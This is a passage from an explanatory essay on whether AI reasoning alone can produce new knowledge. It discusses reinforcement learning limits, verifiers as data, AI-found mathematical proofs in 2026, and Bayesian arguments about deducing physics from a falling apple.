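Cai and colleagues confirmed part of this result in 2026. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the pass rate at 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points. They also tried a method that finds problems the model rarely or never solves, shows it worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applies reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the pass rate was 9.8 points above the base models'. This shows that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but not that the model could have done so alone, because the worked solutions came from a teacher.

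Other researchers are more optimistic. Cai and colleagues cite some who found improvements when they graded the reasoning as well as the final answer, and others who found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. The 2025 work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) argues for the second view. Yue and colleagues themselves blamed current methods, not reinforcement learning in general, and suggested more training and longer interaction with an environment.

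As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that short training runs on small models mostly make existing abilities more reliable. This evidence is much less informative about the far more capable systems that found research-level proofs that year, and those proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

The dispute also depends on how many attempts a model is allowed when deciding what it "could already do". Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a certain proof, and training raises this to one in ten. The ability looks new if the base model gets 256 attempts, but not if it gets many trillions. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce the right reasoning. They reasonably consider their own numbers of attempts realistic, but limiting attempts in this way makes pass@*k* a measure of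 what a model can do with a given amount of computation. In the same sense, trial division could "already" factor RSA-260, but Lu's faster method still added something.

### Is a verifier external data?

Whether these systems learned by pure computation depends on how we classify the verifier. Zenil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of training loop. In a closed loop, a model generates examples and its successor learns to match them. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly all the examples, but rules, a test or a measurement determines what counts as success. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system proposes an explanation, such as an equation or a program, works out its further consequences, and checks them against observations or formal rules.

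Zenil and colleagues put chess and formal proof in the second group. The rules of chess don't depend on the player's opinions, and a proof checker can reject a proof however confident the model is. They therefore don't consider AlphaZero a counterexample to their claim that a closed loop has no tendency to improve.

The opposing view is that a proof checker or a set of rules only adds more computation. Finzi and colleagues compare AlphaZero to mathematicians who derive new knowledge from axioms "without external information", and treat both as examples of computation creating information.

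These views are compatible, because a verifier can be independent of a model's opinions without supplying any external data. Python, Lean and the rules of chess, for example, would work just as well as verifiers if they were sealed in a room with the model. Each takes up limited space and comes from outside once, like the model's training data, and everything it does afterwards is computation. The self-training of AlphaZero and Absolute Zero therefore counts as pure computation if we include the verifier in the system.

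We couldn't seal a thermometer, a laboratory or a panel of human judges inside the system without losing information, because their later answers depend on the outside world. The verifier in Yi and colleagues' theory is a less obvious source of external data. It contains information about roughly where the true value lies, which the model's own data don't fully determine, so even its yes-or-no answers can carry external data. If we sealed in a fixed copy of the verifier, the model could extract the information already in it but never correct the verifier's mistakes.

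The definition of the system doesn't change what a model can learn from a verifier. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid, but not to learn the mass of an electron, unless someone has already put the measurement into the premises.

Many subjects have no verifier of this kind. Nobody has a program that can reliably judge an essay or a research plan, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. *J-Zero* (2026) notes that the judge's ability then limits how much the model can improve, and tries to raise that limit by training the two together. Zenil and colleagues see this as the difficult case for any system meant to keep improving itself in every field, because the judge has to improve too. If the judge and the model come to share a mistake, their agreement will look like progress, and the training loop may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

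## What do the mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026 show?

Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, so a model's mistakes are less likely to go unnoticed than in most subjects. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so it is a good place to see how far reasoning alone can go. In 2026 AI models settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The results differ greatly in how much people contributed and in how well anyone understands the proofs.

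### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 gives nearly 2*n* pairs, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. With a spacing of 1/5, most points have 12 neighbours one unit away, which gives nearly 6*n* pairs. Four of these neighbours are five steps along the point's row or column, and the other eight are three steps along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbours, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

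Larger grids allow still more neighbours, but their number grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with more than *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. However small δ is, this eventually exceeds the number of pairs in a square grid of *n* points.

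Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. They write that it relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to work in algebraic number theory by Ellenberg and Venkatesh; Golod and Shafarevich; and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were not new, although their use on this problem apparently was. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, received the proof at the start of a weekend and had decided by Monday to write up an improvement.

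### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map calculates three numbers from three others by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes at each point. Where the Jacobian isn't zero, no two nearby inputs give the same output. The conjecture is that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two inputs anywhere give the same output, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

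Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in July 2026, during the World Cup final. By the next morning others had verified it, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean. They note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, Anthropic's model, with work leading to the map. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

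(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check these three values by hand.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) explains why the map was so much harder to find than to check. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so trying maps blindly would almost certainly fail.

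Mathematicians soon found a reason why this counterexample works. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic *Q* gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could be *L*, so three different pairs (*L*, *Q*) give the same cubic. But if *L* and *Q* have no root in common, a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and we can still tell which root belongs to *L*. Multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

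The pairs have five coefficients between them, and two extra conditions reduce the five dimensions to three. With the right conditions, the remaining space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this last step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite and the solution breaks down. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the two documents OpenAI released: a Lean proof and a manuscript in ordinary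 mathematical prose.

The same week, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published related results for several fluid equations, with significant help from AI. Tao (2026) traces their method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple, which the larger motion amplifies exponentially until the ripple dominates. A finer ripple then grows on top of that one, and the process repeats infinitely many times in a finite period, after which the flow breaks down. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an outside force that wasn't perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a smooth one and checked the arguments in Lean.

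In November the pair removed the outside force from the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that specialists had expected. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact solution.

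### A limit on calculation

Another of November's results was about computation. The determinant of a square table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s mathematicians conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP.

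Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this on 23 November, both with Lean versions. Trying short cuts could never have established it, because there are infinitely many.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The prime number theorem leads to an estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x*. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and a standard version of the estimate is too high by 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from a well-understood set. If this hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate is at most (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π) for every *x* above a few thousand, which is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion.

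In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a result on a related question. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November.

Both Alpöge and Claude contributed to the mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar hypothesis for certain curves. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that vanish several times at the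 same point, as (*x* − 1)³ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating the effect with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain's length grows like √*X*.

Alpöge's timeline for the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted this sustained guidance by an expert with the 377 results that OpenAI published in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who sees most of the number theory of the past 50 years in the argument.

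A draft in prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published only the Lean version, which has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) It certifies the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.
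- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half of 1% of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through six checkers, and all of them accepted it. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while an ordinary computer can build the short version in an hour or two, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Volunteers had earlier tried deleting unused code, but this removed at most 8% of the proof. They also found that the final argument needs only 6.6%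 of the original code. The rest builds tools, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. Both versions prove the same theorems, so the length of the original was a poor guide to how much there was to discover.

### A broken signature scheme

Computation of this kind can also have immediate practical effects. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

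Key strength is measured in bits, so halving it cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. The weakness followed entirely from what they had published, just as the factors of an RSA number follow from the number itself.

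### Do models only recombine what they have read?

AI models did not copy the year's proofs, since nobody had published a proof to copy. This refutes the common objection that AI models only recombine their training data, if recombining means copying. It is harder to rule out that one key step came from an obscure document. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an unfinished paper's third author, who believes that AI models learned from a draft that had been online since January 2025 without the author's knowledge. The author also describes an AI-written comparison of the draft with a seven-page AI paper on the Jacobian conjecture. (That paper is separate from Fable's counterexample.) A leak like this might explain the source of one idea, but hardly all of the year's results.

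The objection is largely right about the unit distance proof if recombining means putting known tools to new uses. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But most human proofs also use known tools, and choosing them is hard. Suppose a subject has 10,000 known lemmas and a proof needs 20 of them in the right order. There are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences, so someone who knows all the lemmas still has nearly all the work to do. Models also don't always use known methods. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, who had no advanced training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method that no human had thought of.

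Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a stronger version of the objection in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). A language model learns from what people have written, so it will tend to favour beliefs that people have stated often and with authority. Around 1900, much of the evidence and expert opinion counted against heavier-than-air flight, and a model trained on the writing of the time would presumably have reflected that view. The Wright brothers had a theory of what would make flight possible. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, then ran experiments that produced new data. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge often starts with a belief that the existing data don't support, and that AI can't arrive at such beliefs by predicting from past data.

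The unit distance result is hard to reconcile with this argument. Before 2026, mathematicians generally believed that square grids were essentially optimal, and a model trained on their writing would have learned to repeat that view. OpenAI's model instead found that they are not. Felin and Holweg's description fits a model that only imitates text, but developers now also train models with verifiers, which reward correct answers even when they contradict the prevailing view.

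Their point about experiments still holds, though. The model could test an unpopular belief about points in a plane by calculating, but the Wrights had to build a wind tunnel, and no proof would have replaced it. The results also leave open who decides which questions are worth asking. Erdős, Riemann and other people posed the problems, and Mathew prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. The August result on the zeta function is a partial exception, since Anthropic describes it as an unintended byproduct of the attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But that is still far from inventing a concept like negative numbers, which Masley gave as an example of what models might be unable to do.

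Unlike AlphaZero, all of these systems also learned from people's work, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on decades of human number theory. The year's results are therefore strong evidence that computation can extend a large body of knowledge, but weak evidence about whether it could have built that knowledge from axioms alone.

Some of the results did not come from computation alone, because people kept sending the model messages, and Alpöge's suggestions affected where Claude searched. The October results that came from a single prompt are closer to pure computation.

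### Can people know a theorem if nobody understands the proof?

Maier points out that on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from end to end. If knowledge is justified true belief, people still knew that the hypothesis was true, as long as the checks justified their belief.

Philosophers have argued about such checks since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians couldn't survey this proof as they survey ordinary ones, and that they believed the theorem partly because they trusted the computer to work. He considered this trust empirical, like trust in a laboratory instrument.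 If he was right, a machine-checked theorem rests on observation.

Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. We need our eyes to read a printout, but we also need them to read a colleague's proof, and we need memory to follow a long proof of our own. Burge held that sight and memory give us access to the reasoning without becoming part of the justification. He also held that we are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless we have grounds for doubt, and that a computer can pass on such a source's reasoning.

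The mathematicians' work in November fits Tymoczko's description better. They compiled the code on many machines and compared the results, as scientists do when they repeat an experiment. Agreement between checkers is stronger evidence if they would fail for different reasons. The checkers of the Riemann proof share little code, but they all follow Lean's logic, so if that logic had a flaw, all of them might accept the same false proof. Two of them therefore come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one. These checks don't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to read the statement themselves.

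But Tymoczko's argument gives little support to the view that new knowledge needs external data. These people observed that certain computers had run correctly, and that observation taught them about prime numbers only through the proof. Proofs that people write and check raise the same issue. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, which they had found with help from AI models.

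Checking a proof sometimes adds very little information. Anthropic has also published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely by itself in 11 days, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995. Someone who was 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof would gain only 0.0014 bits of information from learning that the theorem is true.

### What understanding adds

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a certified answer isn't yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having the ideas, but AI can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. On this view, OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes question in September without really solving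 the problem.

Even a readable manuscript might not close this gap. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, summarised by Torres, shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof, so a successful check of the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg made a similar point about the Jacobian counterexample. He said that if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured", we would want to learn something from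 the answer as well as have it.

Getting an answer too soon could even do harm. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for what they expected to learn while solving it. The answer itself has little direct use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do.

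These are good reasons to want more than a certificate, but they don't show that a certificate contains nothing new. Thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption. For example, Robin's inequality sets an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. Mathematicians had already proved that the inequality is equivalent to the hypothesis, and volunteers combined that proof with the new one in Lean within two days. In Aaronson's terms, people gained the ability to answer some questions but not others. They could use the theorem in further proofs, but they couldn't adapt its argument to a new problem.

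People can also come to understand a proof after it is found, without making new observations. Tao ranks November's results by how well people have digested them. A proof that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can also break down was readable from the start. The Navier–Stokes paper needed more work, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Mathematicians had already digested the unit distance and Jacobian results, which gave them shorter arguments and reasons they could explain.

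The process has begun for the Riemann hypothesis. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright.

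## What can be learned about the physical world by reasoning alone?

The problems that AI models solved in 2026 had answers that followed from axioms, but most facts about the physical world could have been otherwise. Anyone who wants to know why apples fall has to start from observations, and the same observations usually fit more than one theory.

Suppose all we have is a video of an apple falling in a closed room, speeding up by 9.8 metres per second every second. A huge mass under the floor might be attracting the apple, the room might be inside a spaceship that is accelerating upwards, or floors might pull on everything above them. All three theories predict the same video, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

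Bayes' theorem shows why more calculation doesn't help. For two theories *A* and *B*,

odds after the evidence = odds before × Pr(evidence | *A*) / Pr(evidence | *B*)

If both theories predict the video equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the reasoner studies the video. Any preference between the theories has to come from the starting odds, which statisticians call the prior.

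### The cost of a complicated theory

A popular prior gives simpler theories more weight. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise version, in which each theory is a program that predicts the observations. A program of *k* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose theory *A* takes 100 bits to state and theory *B* takes 130. *A* starts ahead by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Each observation that is twice as likely under *B* as under *A* supplies 1 bit of evidence for *B*. After 30 such observations the theories are equally probable, and after 40 *B* leads by about a thousand to one. A theory of *k* bits therefore needs roughly *k* bits of evidence to overtake a very short rival. Data that both theories predict equally well, even a terabyte of video, contributes nothing to this total.

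Logic alone doesn't justify a prior that favors simpler theories. Which of two short theories counts as simpler can depend on the programming language used to write them. Logic also doesn't guarantee that the world has simple laws. Physicists expect simple laws partly because such laws have worked so far, which is evidence from observation.

### General relativity from a falling apple

The best-known claim about how much could be learned from a good prior and a lot of thought comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140 and Einsteins are one in a thousand. Stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and transmit a grid of 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. After years of work, scientists are left with two theories of the message. A second grid arrives ten years later and favours the theory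 that both grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. The third forces the scientists to make a major revision to the physics, and later grids look much as they expect.

Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes' theorem and watched through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newtonian mechanics might rank higher. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit on what data can reveal, because we can't expect one extra bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that people come nowhere near this limit.

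A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 to a somewhat stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. In titotal's version, the superintelligence would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one picture of an apple and one of grass. Even so, titotal raises the right question, which is what the pictures are evidence for.

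Newton's theory implies that any two masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move toward each other, which counts slightly against the theory for anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. The attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (The figure in titotal's post is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the conclusion still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

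To explain the apple's fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it. titotal points out that a constant pull from the ground or an accelerating spaceship would explain the fall without such an object. The superintelligence also couldn't tell from the video whether gravity weakens with the square of distance, with the cube or not at all, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes.

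At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics. The programs that generated them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced how gravity worked in the scenes by studying the pictures.

### The case for the superintelligence

One answer from Yudkowsky's defenders is that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory for a reasoner that already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. Its central equation is short, and the theory looks complicated to us partly because we learn flat geometry first. Newton's theory is much easier to simulate, but Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's length, not its running time. In reply, titotal said that the short equation gets long once someone writes out its terms, and that Einstein had reasons to want the theory, such as the laws of electromagnetism, that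 three frames wouldn't supply.

Another argument is that a few images could be enough to identify the laws of physics, because they can hold megabytes, while the equations of general relativity and quantum theory together might fit in under a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. But the full theory must also describe how those laws lead to these particular images, including the camera, the planet and the apple, and this description could be far longer than the laws themselves.

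Defenders also argue that the apple is evidence of more than gravity. Apples depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum physics, so a purely Newtonian world might contain no apples at all. Even a computer-generated image of an apple must come from a world with someone to make it. These arguments are ingenious, but they depend on working out which possible laws lead to apples or artists, and nobody knows how feasible that is. An ordinary webcam would also discard most of the useful detail, because it records only three colour values per pixel instead of the light's full spectrum.

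### How much relativity is in the video?

A short calculation helps to settle the part of the dispute that is about gravity. Near the surface of a planet with mass *M* and radius *r*, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of order *GM*/*rc*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. For the Earth this is

(6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 5.97 × 10²⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶ × (3.00 × 10⁸)²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

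If a webcam takes 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 2.2 cm by the third, a fifteenth of a second later. Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ in their predictions by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that distance, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is about one 66-millionth of a pixel.

Software can locate an apple more precisely than one pixel by using its whole outline. Suppose the error is only a hundredth of a pixel. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions differ by δ, each measurement supplies on average

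δ² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

in favour of the correct theory. Here that is 1.7 × 10⁻¹² bits, so it would take about 600 billion videos to get a single bit. Even this is generous. A reasoner that doesn't already know the exact strength of gravity could explain the same tiny difference by adjusting Newton's figure for it.

The comparison between kilobytes and megabytes therefore fails for general relativity. Nearly all the bits in the video describe colour, lighting and sensor noise, and almost none help distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's. Someone could still favour Einstein's theory because it seems simpler or fits better with the rest of physics, but those reasons would come from the prior or from other evidence, not from the apple's fall.

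A better instrument can detect an effect roughly as small as the one on the apple. Gravity is weaker at the height of GPS satellites, which makes their clocks run fast by about 5 parts in 10¹⁰. This adds up to 46 microseconds a day, which atomic clocks detect easily.

### Thinking of a theory and having grounds to believe it

None of this refutes what Yudkowsky actually wrote. A reasoner can think of general relativity without any evidence for it, just as Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before physicists used it. A program could list every theory up to a kilobyte long before seeing a single frame, but a theory that is just one of about 10²⁴⁰⁸ strings on a list is hardly under "direct consideration".

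The apple might help a reasoner think of general relativity even if it can't confirm the theory. One of titotal's alternatives was an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein reached general relativity partly by taking seriously the idea that nobody in a closed room could tell gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence might well notice the same thing. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if he means that a superintelligence could think of the theory, but the calculation shows that it is false if he means that the superintelligence would have good reason to prefer the theory to Newton's.

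Untested ideas are often wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries among statements that the data make more likely than noise but do not settle as true or false. The paper derives a limit on the ratio of true discoveries to false claims that a model can produce among such statements. A model that makes more of these statements will therefore tend to make more false ones too.

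Reasoning can greatly narrow the range of possible physical theories. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) takes up an old suggestion that someone could have found special relativity by pure logic well before 1905, and sets out a derivation using ideas from the 18th and 19th centuries. In 1910, Vladimir Ignatowski showed that if space and time are the same everywhere and in every direction, and the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed, then the possible theories of motion differ in only one number, a maximum speed. If it is infinite, we get Newton's account of space and time, and if it is finite, we get Einstein's. These assumptions don't determine the maximum speed, so someone has to measure it.

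Reasoning from a well-supported theory can reveal something about the world before anyone observes it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that Einstein applied general relativity to the whole universe in 1917 and found that the universe couldn't stay still. He didn't accept this, so he added the cosmological constant to the equations to keep the universe static. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are receding, as the original equations had implied. But calculation alone couldn't have settled whether to include the constant. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, and most cosmologists put a constant back, with a value that comes from observation.

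### Models trained only on old text

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists in 1911 already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and they had special relativity and precise evidence that all objects fall at the same rate. If a model passed without help, it would have reached a new theory about the physical world purely by computation on evidence it already had.

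Philip Ball examined attempts at this kind of "Einstein test" in *Nature* in 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of Ball's article, concludes that AI is still some way from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

The most direct attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. 网易's *Nature：AI重生到1900，这一世抢先爱因斯坦提出光量子* (2026) describes how Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1900. Hla then trained it further on more than 2,600 historical works of physics. Any document that contained terms such as "Einstein" or "quantum mechanics" was deleted.

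One test of GPT-1900 was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Light below a certain frequency releases no electrons, however bright it is. Above that frequency, brighter light releases more electrons, and a higher frequency gives each electron more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on the frequency. One of GPT-1900's answers was that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to part of Einstein's idea. But the model failed most of the physics tasks, and Hla thinks it was far from rediscovering light quanta.

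Even that one answer needed a good deal of help. Hla selected the relevant facts and pointed out which classical assumptions they seemed to contradict, drawing on knowledge of what physicists later discovered. Modern Claude models wrote practice questions and answers for GPT-1900 and graded its work during reinforcement learning. A grader that knows quantum theory can pass some of it on through its scores, even without mentioning it. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* also notes that the standard version of the model was trained on some data from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate version without it.

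Other groups have had similar trouble. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Despite a filter to remove later material, the model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later material can get in through recent introductions and footnotes in old books, or through documents with the wrong date. Modern software for reading scanned pages is more accurate than older software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

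Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from 54 billion tokens of text. When they taught the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers made from words in a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the". They still consider leaks difficult to eliminate completely.

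Researchers often check for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years. Levine and colleagues found that their model predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less well, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This doesn't prove a clean cutoff, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in a model of classical Chinese whose training text included the history used as the test.

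### Why the failures prove little

These models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing scores about 25%, GPT-1900's base model scored 36.7%, and the 1930 model scored 55.8%. A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 77.4%. If a model struggles with school science, its failure to discover relativity is very weak evidence of what a much better reasoner could do.

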